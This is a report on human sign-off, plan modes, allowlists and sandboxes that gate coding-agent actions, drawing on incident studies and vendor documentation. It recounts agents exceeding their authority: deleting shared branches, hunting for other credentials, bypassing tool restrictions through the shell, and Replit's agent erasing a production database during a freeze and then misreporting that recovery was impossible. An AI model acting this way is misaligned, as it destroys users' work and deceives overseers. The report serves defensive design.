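# Human sign-off and quarantine before model-generated code runs: designs, costs and deployments

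## What a gate does and where it can stand

A coding agent is a program in which a large language model writes software and acts on a computer by editing files, running commands, installing packages and testing the result. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. Many agents run on a developer's own machine with that developer's privileges, so a command the model writes can do almost anything the developer could.

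A gate is a step that holds the model's code or its effects until a fixed rule, another program, a second model or a person releases them. A sign-off is an approval that a named person records before a change goes further. Quarantine keeps code or its effects away from the real system. A sandbox does this by limiting which files, networks and programs the running code can reach, and staging does it by keeping changes in a separate copy until someone accepts or discards them.

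### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into action. Bolin (2026) describes the cycle Codex follows in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to do one thing, such as run a shell command. The harness carries out the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model returns a final message. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

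Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's internal incident log, in which a developer asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in Git, the version-tracking system most programmers use, and it can exist only on the developer's machine or on a server the whole team shares. The agent's first command was harmless and listed the branches on the shared server. The harness ran it and passed the list back to the model. The model then built a pattern to match the branches it took to be old and issued a command to delete them.

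A gate checks that command before the harness executes it, while the branches are still intact. Without a gate, the deletion runs and colleagues may lose work. Anthropic's reasons for refusing this command are that the request was vague, that nobody can reverse the deletion, and that the user may have meant only the local branches. After a refusal, according to Anthropic's documentation, the model receives a rejection message in place of the command's output, and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. Here it might propose deleting only the local branches, or ask the user which ones to remove.

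An instruction in the prompt, such as "never delete remote branches", is not a gate. The model usually follows it, but the harness will still execute the command if the model does not. In long sessions, the instruction can also be lost when the harness summarises older parts of the conversation to save space.

### Why an action may be dangerous

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be overeager, so it understands the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorised. One agent in the incident log hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens instead of asking. An agent may also make an honest mistake about how far an action reaches, for instance by treating a shared resource as a test copy. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a file, web page or tool output, and the agent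 follows them. The agent loop creates this exposure by passing tool output straight into the next prompt. Finally, the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not see such misaligned behaviour in practice, though it evaluates every model for it before release.

The boundaries between the four cases are blurry. Anthropic attributes the deletion of remote branches to overeagerness, but also describes it as a misinterpreted instruction, which sounds more like a mistake. Blocking the action works in all four cases, so the distinction matters less for a gate than for someone trying to fix the model. It matters more for detection, because a gate that searches for signs of attack will pass an overeager action, which contains no hostile text and looks like sensible problem-solving.

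### What public reports show

One company's incident log can illustrate these failures only in its own agents. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) compiled a wider record of 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blogs and 11 from the US government's National Vulnerability Database. The reports covered 13 harnesses. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its output.

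They counted 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits with a demonstrated path of attack, and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated impact. Among the 207 incidents and exploits, 44% involved overwriting files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets such as passwords or access keys. The damage reached outside the project folder in 42% of cases, so a gate that watches only that folder could miss it. Where the outcome was known, the user could not fully recover in 40% of cases (23% lost everything affected and 17% lost part of it) and recovered only with substantial effort in another 29%. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

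The researchers sorted the causes into three groups, and one report could fall into several.

| Where the cause lay | Reports (of 290) | Main forms |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | Wrong action (130), instructions not followed (56), prompt injection (21) |
| Harness | 218 | Failed guardrails (147), rigid access policy (130) |
| User | 105 | Automatic approval of everything (80), approval prompts that revealed too little (31) |

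Prompt injection accounts for far fewer reports than plain wrong actions do. In 50 of the wrong actions, the model understood the task but widened its scope, and in 27 it used a tool incorrectly. In one of those 27, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and erased the user's home directory, because an unescaped tilde is shorthand for that directory.

These counts cover only what people chose to publish. Nobody knows how many sessions ran without trouble over the same two years, so the study cannot provide a rate of harm per use. It also cannot rank products. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Codex in 61, but the difference may reflect how many people use each one and where they complain. The large share attributed to the harness needs similar caution, because most of the reports are GitHub issues, where people go to report software defects, and 83 of the 290 describe flaws that had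 not yet hurt anyone. Still, the reports show that the failures are real, varied and often permanent, and that existing gates let many of them through.

### Five questions about any gate

Five questions help in comparing gates: what does the gate hold, who or what decides, what evidence does the decider see, what happens on refusal, and what happens if nobody answers?

Most gates hold back very few actions. In an illustrative snapshot OpenAI published of 10,000 actions by Codex inside the company, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox and ran without review. An automated reviewer, a second model that allows or refuses actions in place of a person, examined the other 720 and refused 7. The safety of such an arrangement depends heavily on the sandbox boundary, which exempted the 9,280 actions from review.

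*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes mechanical gates from attentional ones. A mechanical gate blocks an action until some condition holds, such as a valid signature. It enforces the condition reliably, but meeting the condition may not establish what people care about. An attentional gate shows a person evidence and requires a decision. The person may click without scrutinizing the evidence, especially once answering many prompts has reduced their attention, which is called approval fatigue. An automated reviewer has features of both gates, since it runs every time without fatigue but relies on judgement that can be wrong.

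Even a careful reviewer can judge only from the information available. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a developer who builds a project that contains a malicious dependency, a piece of outside code the project relies on. The approval prompt shows an ordinary build command, so the developer can approve it without knowing that the build will read their private login key and change their command-line settings.

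A gate's refusals have to be enforced. Jarmak built a queue to hold decisions for human approval, audited it, and found that commands could run without the validation the queue was meant to enforce. Agents can also find another route to the same effect. Zhong and colleagues found 77 reports in which a restriction on the harness's built-in tools did not cover the shell, so an agent refused permission to read a file with the reading tool could print it with a shell command. Some harnesses therefore limit repeated attempts. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's auto mode, in which an automated reviewer replaces most approval prompts, returns the decision to the person after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

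A gate also needs a rule for when no one responds, because many agents run overnight or on unattended servers. A gate that fails closed treats the lack of a response as a refusal. YoloFS, an experimental filesystem by Zhong and colleagues, denies a file access if the user does not respond in time, and Claude Code by default denies calls that need approval when it runs without an interactive user. The Codex harness described in OpenAI's *Auto-review* reports timeouts to the agent separately from refusals, with a note that a timeout alone does not prove an action unsafe. A gate that fails open lets the action through when something breaks. Some scripts around Jarmak's approval queue did this when a required component was missing. Testers can find such faults by removing each component in a contained test and checking whether the action still runs.

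### Where a gate can stand

A gate can stand at several points between a request and its final consequences. The example of deleting old branches shows how much the choice matters.

- Before changes begin, the model may read and propose, and a person approves its plan. A plan that mentioned the shared server would expose the misunderstanding before the model had proposed any deletion.
- Before a command, the harness holds one tool call. The decider sees the exact deletion command, though perhaps not which branches the pattern matches.
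- Before the effects become permanent, the code has already run, but its changes sit in a separate copy. This protects local files well. It cannot bring back branches that the command has deleted on a remote server, and it cannot make an agent unread a secret.
- Before a merge, a reviewer examines a proposed change to the code before it joins the main version. The branch deletion would never come up, because it changed no code.
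- Before deployment, someone approves the release of finished code to the systems that customers use. The deletion would be just as invisible here.

Later gates interrupt people less often and let them judge finished work, including whether it does what they wanted. However, they cannot prevent harm that the agent does before reaching them. An early gate can let bad code through, because a person who approves a sensible plan has not yet seen the code that will carry it out. Teams that face both risks need gates at more than one point.

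### Miss rate and false-block rate

Two numbers describe how well a gate separates dangerous actions from harmless ones. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and the false-block rate is the share of harmless actions it stops. Anthropic calls these the false-negative rate and the false-positive rate.

Suppose a gate reviews 1,000 proposed actions, of which 10 are dangerous and 990 harmless, and stops 8 of the dangerous ones and 99 of the harmless ones. Its miss rate is 2 out of 10, or 20%, and its false-block rate is 99 out of 990, or 10%. Because dangerous actions are rare, even this modest false-block rate means that only 8 of the 107 stopped actions were dangerous. Neither rate means much alone, since a gate that refuses everything has a miss rate of zero, but its false-block rate is 100% and no one could work with it.

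The miss rate is the harder of the two to measure, because someone has to know which actions were dangerous. OpenAI's snapshot shows that the reviewer refused 7 of 720 actions, but not whether any of the 713 it approved should have been stopped. One solution is to plant dangerous actions and count how many get through. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one planted dangerous command among their approval prompts. Of these testers, 143 caught it, a miss rate of about 86%, while Anthropic's automated reviewer missed 11% of the same commands. The comparison gives no false-block rate for either the testers or the automated reviewer.

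A miss rate also covers only the actions that reach the gate. If an agent uses the shell to read a file that the reading tool would have refused, the reading tool's rule is never checked, and a test of that rule alone would record no miss.

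## Keeping analysis apart from making changes

Plan mode is a setting in which the agent may only read and propose changes until a person approves its plan.

In Claude Code, a developer turns on plan mode with a keystroke or by typing `/plan` before a request. The agent then reads files, searches the code and runs shell commands to explore. Those commands need checking because even an exploratory command, such as one that runs a test suite, can write files. According to Anthropic, the automated reviewer checks them by default. If the reviewer is unavailable, Claude Code asks the user about any command outside a built-in read-only set.

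The agent writes its plan to a text file and calls a tool that presents it to the user. The user can accept the plan and leave the later actions to the automated reviewer, accept it and approve each edit by hand, or reject it and tell the agent what to change. The user can also open the plan in an editor and rewrite parts of it before deciding. Accepting the plan ends plan mode, and the harness lets the agent edit the project's source files only after that.

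### The Replit incident

In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted a live production database after its user had told it to change nothing. Replit is a browser-based service on which people build and publish software by describing what they want to an agent. The user, Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded the software-business community SaaStr, was testing the service and posting about it daily. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes his instruction as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". Lemkin discovered the deletion on the ninth day of his test. By the agent's count, the database had held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

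The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. Fortune reported that he recovered the data manually anyway. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that still existed. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged the claim.

One of the agent's explanations was that it had "panicked instead of thinking". This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model asked to explain a failure will produce a plausible explanation, and this one had been wrong about whether the data was recoverable. A post by Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, is more informative. He confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data, and wrote that this "should never be possible".

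Masad announced that Replit was automatically separating development and production databases, improving rollback, and building a planning or chat-only mode. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and inspects live data through a read-only copy. Changes to the structure of the development database, such as a new column, reach production only when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a migrated copy, and waits for approval.

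Some gaps remain. If the agent renames a column during development and the user does not confirm the rename when publishing, Replit drops the data in that column. The restriction covers only the production database that Replit manages, so a developer who connects an app to an outside database has to arrange the separation there. Some older apps that users had copied from other apps also still shared a database with the originals, including published versions, until Replit shut those databases down in June 2026.

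Replit has shipped a planning mode, *Plan Mode*, which it says gives guidance "without modifying your project's code or data". The user can revise, cancel or approve a plan. Approved work runs either in the current session or as a background task, which by default holds its changes for further review before applying them.

Of these changes, separating the databases would most reliably have saved Lemkin's data, because it works in whichever mode the user has chosen, whereas a planning mode protects only users who remember to turn it on.

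### Freezes in words and freezes in the harness

As far as the public accounts show, Lemkin's freeze was only text in the conversation, and nothing outside the model checked the deletion against it. With today's separation, the same command would reach the development copy, or a read-only copy that rejects it, whether or not the model understood the freeze.

Some tools now offer a middle course, in which a second model checks the agent's actions against what the user has said. If a user of Claude Code's auto mode writes "don't push" or "wait until I review before deploying", this reviewer blocks matching actions that it would otherwise allow. The agent cannot lift the restriction by deciding that the condition has been met. But Anthropic warns that the reviewer finds these restrictions by rereading the conversation each time, so they too can be lost when the conversation is summarised. For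 a firm guarantee, the company recommends a deny rule, a setting that blocks matching commands in every mode.

A written instruction is still useful because it takes seconds to write and can express a wish that no setting covers. It is a poor choice when failing to follow it once would destroy something.

### How tools enforce the change of mode

Plan modes look similar on screen but differ considerably in how they are enforced. In *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, Ronacher (2025) inspected how Claude Code implemented the feature in December 2025. He found that the file-editing tool was still present, partly because the agent used it to write the plan, although he had expected the harness to make the tools read-only. Repeated reminders to the model not to edit anything else were the only enforcement he could find.

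Anthropic's current documentation describes a stronger plan mode, in which edits stay blocked until the user approves the plan. The exception is interactive terminal sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permissions. There, the harness instructs the model to plan but does not enforce the restriction, so nearly any edit or command the model attempts will run. Ronacher habitually worked with permissions bypassed, so his finding may describe this exception, an older version, or both. The exception is not rare, since Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. A developer who normally skips all checks and now switches to plan mode probably wants more protection than usual. Anthropic's training lesson *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point* tells engineers that Claude cannot edit files until they accept the plan, and does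 not mention the exception.

Codex controls planning and permissions separately. OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI* lists `/plan`, which asks for a plan before any work, and `/permissions`, which sets what Codex may do without asking. Vaughan (2026), in *Dynamic Session Control in Codex CLI*, notes that entering plan mode leaves the sandbox unchanged, so if the sandbox allowed writing to the project before, it still does during planning. Read-only mode is stricter, and the operating system enforces it. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent can read files in this mode but needs approval to edit, run commands or use the network. If the user also turns off approval prompts, it can only read.

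Cursor, a code editor built around an agent, has had trouble stopping its agent from changing code in Plan mode. In a 2026 thread on its forum, *Plan mode triggers code changes*, a user reported that the agent edited the code when asked for a revised plan. Cursor's staff called this a known issue across several models and said it was more likely in long conversations. They suggested starting a new chat or rephrasing the request, but neither helped the user, and they had no date for a fix. One would expect a restriction to weaken as a conversation grows if it rests mainly on the model's instructions. Grida, a design-software project, calls such a mode "leaky" in its specification and recommends that the harness prevent the model from using tools that make changes.

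| Setting | What holds changes back | Who can start it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code plan mode | Harness blocks edits; automated reviewer or user checks commands | User or agent | User switches mode or approves the plan |
| Claude Code plan mode, terminal session with bypass available | Mainly instructions to the model | User or agent | User switches mode or approves the plan |
| Codex plan mode | Instructions, plus whatever sandbox was already set | User | User switches mode or approves the plan |
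| Codex read-only mode | Operating system | User | User changes the permissions; the agent may ask for single exceptions |
| Cursor Plan mode | Limits that the agent sometimes ignored in early 2026 | User | User clicks Build |

In Anthropic's *Tools reference*, Claude Code's tool for entering plan mode needs no permission, but its tool for leaving does. xAI's agent can also enter plan mode by itself when a task looks ambiguous, according to *Plan Mode*. This is sensible, because the agent only gives up power by entering and gains it by leaving. In its stricter specification, Grida objects to any design in which the model silently changes its own scope. That seems overcautious for entering plan mode, since the worst result is an unwanted delay.

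### Why people reject more plans than commands

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of requests to permit a single action. Several differences besides how many problems people catch could produce this gap, so the figures do not show that people catch thirteen times as many problems when they review plans.

Plans are rarer, so a person can give each one more attention. Fatigue matters, because Anthropic's paid testers caught fewer planted commands later in their sessions. But they also missed most of the dangerous commands near the start, so the rarity of plans probably explains only part of the gap.

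A plan may also be easier to judge than a permission request, because it describes the whole approach in ordinary language. A permission request often shows one command whose effects depend on files the person has not read. The published figures do not measure whether plans are easier to judge.

The most important difference is probably that people reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger. They may prefer another library, a smaller change or a different order of work. Claude Code's refusal button reads "No, keep planning", so it is also the ordinary way to ask for a revision. Anthropic's training lesson tells engineers to question the plan and keep revising until someone who never saw the conversation could carry it out. A developer who follows that advice might reject three drafts of a safe plan. By contrast, most single requests are for routine commands, and approving those is usually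 correct.

If one plan in 100 contained a dangerous step and users always noticed it, only 1 of the 39 rejections would have caught a danger. The 39% figure is good evidence that people read plans and use them to steer the work, but it doesn't measure the miss rate or the false-block rate.

### What can happen after approval

An approved plan is prose, and the agent can then run commands that depart from it. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes plans in coding agents as "only advisory". The study analysed 21,120 runs in which agents tried to fix reported bugs under eight variations of a standard plan: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it, and validate the patch.

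They scored each run on three fractions: the share of planned phases that occurred (coverage), the share that first occurred in the right order (order), and the number of planned phases divided by the number of distinct phases planned or performed (fidelity). Overall compliance is the geometric mean:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

An agent scores 1, 3/4 and 1, or about 0.91 overall, if it carries out all four phases and adds no others but starts reproducing the bug before reading the code.

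Compliance varied by model and was on average 13% lower on a harder set of bugs. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations and improved the success rate. A poor plan did more harm than having no plan, and adding sensible-looking phases near the start sometimes made results worse. This suggests that people who edit a plan before approving it could make results worse, though the study used generic plans rather than ones a user had reviewed for a particular task.

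*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested models that wrote a plan for each task, which was then given as text to an ordinary agent loop. On a standard set of real software bugs, 12% to 25% of runs carried out all the declared steps in order, depending on the model. The range was 33% to 48% for plans with fewer than four steps and 4% to 16% for plans with six or seven. With harnesses that enforced the plan's structure, the share of bugs fixed rose from 36% to 44%.

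All three models were fairly small open ones, so leading products may do better. The measure is also strict about order, though skipping a redundant step is not dangerous. But it allows extra actions between steps, so an agent that followed its plan perfectly and also deleted a database would count as faithful. Liu and colleagues do penalise extra phases, but a patch to the wrong file would still count as patching. Neither study measured how often agents exceed what a user approved, which is the most important figure for an approval gate.

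Teams can check afterwards whether the work followed the approved plan. Anthropic's lesson recommends a plan that names the files to change, the order of work, the risks and the tests. Higher-risk plans go to a technical lead or architect first. The team stores the approved plan with the code, and a reviewer later compares the finished changes with it. If the work departs from the plan, the engineer updates the plan in the same commit. The final version may therefore match the code only because someone rewrote it, so the reviewer also has to read the plan's history. Like any review before a merge, this comparison misses commands that change no code, such as deleting a remote branch, so those still need a separate check before they run.

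### When planning first is not worth the delay

Planning takes time and sometimes money, since Replit charges for work in plan mode as it does for building. Cursor's *Plan mode* recommends planning when requirements are unclear or a change touches many files, and skipping it for quick changes or tasks the user has done many times. xAI also recommends skipping it for work such as obvious bug fixes, renames and formatting. For these, reading the finished change usually takes less time than reading a plan and then the change. Pure research doesn't need a plan either, though an enforced read-only mode is still useful.

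These lists sort tasks by complexity, which predicts wasted work reasonably well but predicts damage poorly. A large restructuring in a project with full version history is complex but fairly easy to undo, while deleting a table of customer records takes one short command and may be permanent. OpenAI's defaults partly account for this, since Codex recommends read-only mode when it starts in a folder without version control. A written plan for a short but irreversible command adds little information beyond the command itself, so effort is better spent on withholding access or checking the exact command before it runs.

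## Choosing what may run without asking

Most tool calls are harmless, so harnesses handle them with preset rules and ask a person to approve only the rest. An allow rule lets matching operations run without approval, a deny rule blocks them, and an ask rule requires approval every time. The allowlist consists of the user's allow rules and the operations the harness treats as safe by default.

### The order of the checks

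Anthropic documents the order for Claude Code, which passes each tool call down this list until something settles it:

1. Hooks, which are small programs the user supplies to inspect calls, can refuse it.
2. A deny rule blocks it.
3. An ask rule sends it to the user.
4. The permission mode may approve it. One mode, for instance, accepts file edits inside the project.
5. An allow rule approves it, and so does a built-in list of read-only operations.
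6. Claude Code asks the user.

If the user has turned on the sandbox, it can replace the last step for shell commands. In its "auto-allow" setting, most commands that would have needed the user's approval run inside the sandbox without it, although deny rules and ask rules for particular commands still apply. In auto mode, a second model handles most of the remaining approvals.

A rule's place in this order matters more than how specific it is. If a user denies every command beginning with `aws` and allows `aws s3 ls`, Claude Code blocks both. Other harnesses use a different order. In Docker's *Permissions*, allow rules come before ask rules. Suppose a developer allows all `git` commands but wants to be asked before `git push`, which sends work to a shared server. Claude Code would ask, but a harness with Docker's order would push without asking. Copying a list from one tool to another can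 therefore remove a safeguard without warning.

According to OpenAI's *Rules*, a Codex user's rules decide which commands may run outside the sandbox, and when several rules match, the strictest applies. An allow rule grants more in Codex than in Claude Code because it lets a command run outside the sandbox as well as run without asking the user.

### Three commands

Suppose an agent working on a web project wants to read a file, run the tests and contact a server.

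Suppose an agent runs `cat README.md` to read the project's introduction. Claude Code runs the command because `cat` is on its read-only list, and Codex runs it because its sandbox permits reading. Neither asks for approval unless a deny rule covers the file.

It then runs `npm test`, which starts whatever test program the project defines. Tests can write files, so the command isn't on Claude Code's read-only list. With no sandbox and no matching rule, Claude Code asks for approval and offers to save a rule so it won't have to ask again. With the sandbox in auto-allow mode, the tests run without a prompt but can write only to the project and a few other permitted folders. Codex does much the same by default.

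Finally, the agent runs `curl example.com` to fetch a page from a server. Without a sandbox, Claude Code needs the user's approval to run the command. With one, the command starts, but it can reach the internet only through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that the proxy checks the destination against the permitted domains and has the user confirm any new one. Codex's sandbox has no network access by default, so Codex needs the user's approval before the command can connect.

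### Defaults in six harnesses

In 2026, Zhong and colleagues compared the default protections of six harnesses: policies on built-in file tools, filters that match the text of shell commands, and sandboxes.

| Harness | Built-in tools, inside the project | Built-in tools, outside the project | Default filter on shell commands | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks before writing | Asks | About 150 rules | Optional |
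| Codex | Allows | Asks to read, refuses to write | 120 rules | On, with reruns outside it |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks | 10 rules | None |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | Asks before writing | Refuses | 75 rules | Optional |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows | None | On, with reruns outside it |
| GitHub Copilot in VS Code | Asks before writing | Refuses | 122 rules | Optional |

Cursor has no default filter and relies on its sandbox, whereas OpenCode has no sandbox, so its ten rules and any the user adds are the only automatic check on shell commands. The number of rules is a poor measure of safety because one broad rule can undo many careful ones.

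Two of the rows have changed. According to Anthropic, interactive Claude Code sessions now start in auto mode, which approves most edits inside the project without asking. "Asks before writing" now applies only to Manual mode, which users have to select. The sandbox is still off by default.

OpenAI's documentation now states that Codex requests approval to edit files outside the project, rather than blocking the edit outright. The comparison lists no way for users to set their own file policy in Codex, but OpenAI's *Permissions* shows a profile that blocks all files ending in `.env`, where developers often keep passwords and keys. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, reports that since version 0.150.0 the Linux sandbox also blocks access to a path when it cannot determine which policy applies. Earlier versions could allow this access.

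Both strict and permissive defaults caused trouble in the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. In harnesses that allow all writes inside the project, agents overwrote credential files and discarded uncommitted work. But one Cursor user who found delete protection too obstructive turned it off so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

### Why the text of a command is weak evidence

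`make` is a build tool that takes its instructions from a project file called the Makefile. By convention, `make clean` removes the files that an earlier build produced. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, which runs the two steps in order. In one project, the Makefile's "clean" instruction deletes only the `build` folder, but in another it deletes the source code and the whole version history.

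An allow rule for `make clean` approves the command in both projects, and a deny rule blocks it in both. Reading the Makefile before writing the rule helps only in that project, and only until someone changes it. A rule in a developer's personal settings is therefore riskier than one tied to a single project, because personal settings apply everywhere. When a user chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code normally limits the saved rule to the current repository.

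A text filter checks how a command is written, but the harm depends on what the command does in a particular project at a particular moment.

Wu and colleagues tested this with 102 pairs of tasks. Within each pair, the request and the command were identical, but the command started a destructive tool in one task and a harmless tool in the other. Approvers that relied on text blocked both. The researchers designed the pairs so that the text didn't reveal which tool was destructive, so the test shows that the problem exists but not how often it arises in ordinary work. The reports gathered by Zhong and colleagues suggest that it also occurs outside the laboratory, since 52 of the 290 involved a filter that failed because it examined the command and not its effects. One answer is to run the command in a disposable copy and judge what it did.

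Harnesses limit some of the damage by checking each command in a chain separately. In Claude Code, permission to run `git add` doesn't cover a deletion chained to it. If Claude Code can't fully parse a command, it asks for approval rather than treating the command as read-only. Codex also splits simple chains, but it treats more complicated scripts as a single command.

A text allow rule that is too narrow makes the user answer an extra question, while a deny rule with the same flaw can let a harmful command run. Anthropic says deny and ask rules cover the way Claude usually writes a command and are not a security boundary around the program. Allow rules are therefore a reasonable way to save time, but a prohibition that must hold also needs to be enforced by the sandbox.

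### What users put on their lists

Many users allow far more than a few familiar commands. Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for the shell by hand, while 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed whole interpreters. An interpreter, such as Python or Node, runs any program written in its language, so Anthropic considers such a rule practically the same as allowing everything.

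It is unclear from the wording whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. In the first case, 48% of active users, and nearly all who had written a rule, had one that allows practically anything. In the second, about 24% of active users did. Even at the lower figure, Manual mode requires approval for much less than its name suggests for a large group of users. Anthropic also reported that the share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks.

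*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of OpenAI's internal users also allowed every command beginning with `python`, but gives no percentage. Because Codex's allow rules apply outside the sandbox, such a rule lets any Python program run with the developer's full access to files and the network.

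Trębacz and colleagues blame interruptions for broad permission rules. The actions that had to wait for approval were often trivial, such as a simple Python script or an ordinary network request. Agents also write many short scripts, each slightly different, so a rule for one exact command soon stops matching. Users can stop the approval requests in a few seconds by allowing `python`. They probably do this more because the boundary for approval is badly placed than because they have carefully decided to trust every Python program, and telling them to be careful will not remove the interruptions.

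### Why auto mode sets broad rules aside

Claude Code's auto mode checks the user's rules before it consults the second model. If a rule allowed all Python commands, the harness would approve every Python program at that first step, without consulting the second model. Anthropic notes that these are the commands "most capable of causing damage".

When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code ignores rules that allow every shell command, any use of an interpreter, or the commands that package managers use to run scripts. It keeps narrow rules such as `npm test`. The settings file does not change, and the broad rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode. A developer who switches to Manual mode to watch the agent more closely may therefore find that Python programs now run without any check.

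Anthropic describes its list of dangerous rules as a best effort that will inevitably be incomplete. One of its own examples shows how hard it is to judge how much a rule permits. A sample allowlist in a May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Configure permissions* included `git * main`, in which the asterisk matches any text. Claude Code now warns users about that rule at startup, because the asterisk replaces the name of the git operation and so permits any operation.

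### Narrow lists, broad lists and sandboxes

A narrow list is easy to understand but takes work to maintain. The user needs an entry for each routine command, and a small change in how the agent writes a command means it has to ask again. OpenAI's own configuration, published in *Running Codex safely*, has a good example of an entry, which allows two operations that view or list pull requests (proposed code changes) and records that the purpose is read-only inspection. Codex also lets users attach examples to a rule of commands that should and shouldn't match, and checks them when it loads the rule.

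A broad list needs almost no upkeep and rarely blocks legitimate work, but it removes most of the protection. OpenAI recommends precise entries such as `cargo test`, which runs a Rust project's tests, rather than broad ones such as `python` or `curl`. It warns that broad rules often remove the boundary that its automated reviewer is supposed to guard.

Sandboxes avoid the weakness of text rules because the operating system restricts what a program can reach, however the agent wrote the command. They also remove most requests for approval, as OpenAI's snapshot of Codex showed. But some legitimate work fails in a sandbox. Among the 290 reports, Zhong and colleagues found 41 in which the sandbox was a poor fit for the work, including cases where it blocked test suites, project builds and access to graphics processors.

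When such a block happens, the harness often asks to rerun the command without the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues attribute these requests to the usual sandboxing tools, which need a complete policy before a program starts and cannot pause it at an unexpected file while a person decides. The program fails instead, and the user has to choose between changing the policy and rerunning the command outside the sandbox. Repeated requests push people to turn the sandbox off altogether.

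Rerunning a command outside the sandbox also gives it far more access than it needs. A build that failed because it couldn't write to one folder now has all of the developer's access. Anthropic recommends adding the missing folder or domain to the sandbox's settings instead, which takes longer the first time but prevents the same request from recurring. Exempting a whole tool makes sense only if the tool cannot work inside the sandbox and the user trusts it fully.

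Allow rules can also weaken a sandbox. In Claude Code, an allow rule that matches a command also approves rerunning it outside the sandbox. If a user allows `npm test` to avoid prompts and the sandbox blocks the tests, Claude Code can rerun them outside it without asking. Users can require a prompt for such reruns with an ask rule, or forbid them with a strict setting.

A sandbox does little to protect files inside its boundary. An agent can still delete any project file it may write to, or leak a password that the sandbox lets it read. Codex makes the project's version history read-only by default, which protects it from accidental deletion but means that saving a change to it (a commit) needs an exception. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands but not the built-in file tools, which follow the permission rules. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default runs commands without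 it. A setting that makes the program exit instead is safer for anyone relying on the sandbox.

Most projects should rely mainly on a sandbox, with a short list of narrow exceptions for commands that need more access. Broad rules for running commands without approval are hard to justify even as a convenience, because a sandbox removes most of the same approval prompts while still limiting the damage.

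### An allowlist for a small web project

Suppose two developers share the code for a small JavaScript website through Git. A program called npm installs packages and runs the project's scripts, and a file named `.env` holds the password for a payment service. The developers use Claude Code in Manual mode with the sandbox on, and choose the sandbox's "regular permissions" setting over auto-allow. Commands then run inside the sandbox, but Claude Code still asks before running any that the list doesn't cover.

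| Decision | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | `Bash(npm test)` | The agent runs the tests after almost every change. Without an asterisk, the rule covers only this exact command. |
| Allow | `Bash(npm run lint)` | This checks the style of the code, and the developers have read the script behind it. |
| Allow | `Bash(npm run build)` | Building the site writes only to a folder that the developers can recreate. |
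| Allow | `Bash(git add *)` and `Bash(git commit *)` | These save work on the developer's own machine. The asterisks are needed because file names and messages vary. |
| Allow | `WebFetch(domain:docs.example.com)` | The agent often consults this documentation site. The web tool checks the domain itself, which is more reliable than a text rule for `curl`. |
| Ask | `Bash(git push *)` | A push sends changes to the other developer and may start a deployment. |
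| Ask | `Bash(npm install *)` | Installing a package brings in outside code, which may run during installation. |
| Ask | `Bash(dangerouslyDisableSandbox:true)` | This forces a question before any rerun outside the sandbox, even for commands the list allows. |
| Deny | `Read(.env)` | No routine task requires the payment password. |

The list omits reading ordinary project files and running `git status` because Claude Code already permits these. Developers who want fewer questions could switch the sandbox to auto-allow. The npm and Git commands would then run without their allow rules, so those rules could be deleted. The ask and deny rules should stay.

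Anthropic explains that Claude Code adds such rules to the sandbox's restrictions, so the rule for `.env` also stops the tests from reading the file. If the tests need a password, the developers can give them a separate file with a dummy one.

The allowlist should leave out `node *` and `npx *`, because both can run almost any program. It should also leave out `npm run *`, which would cover every script in the project, including one that deploys the site. Auto mode may ignore even the two exact `npm run` entries and send those commands to its second model.

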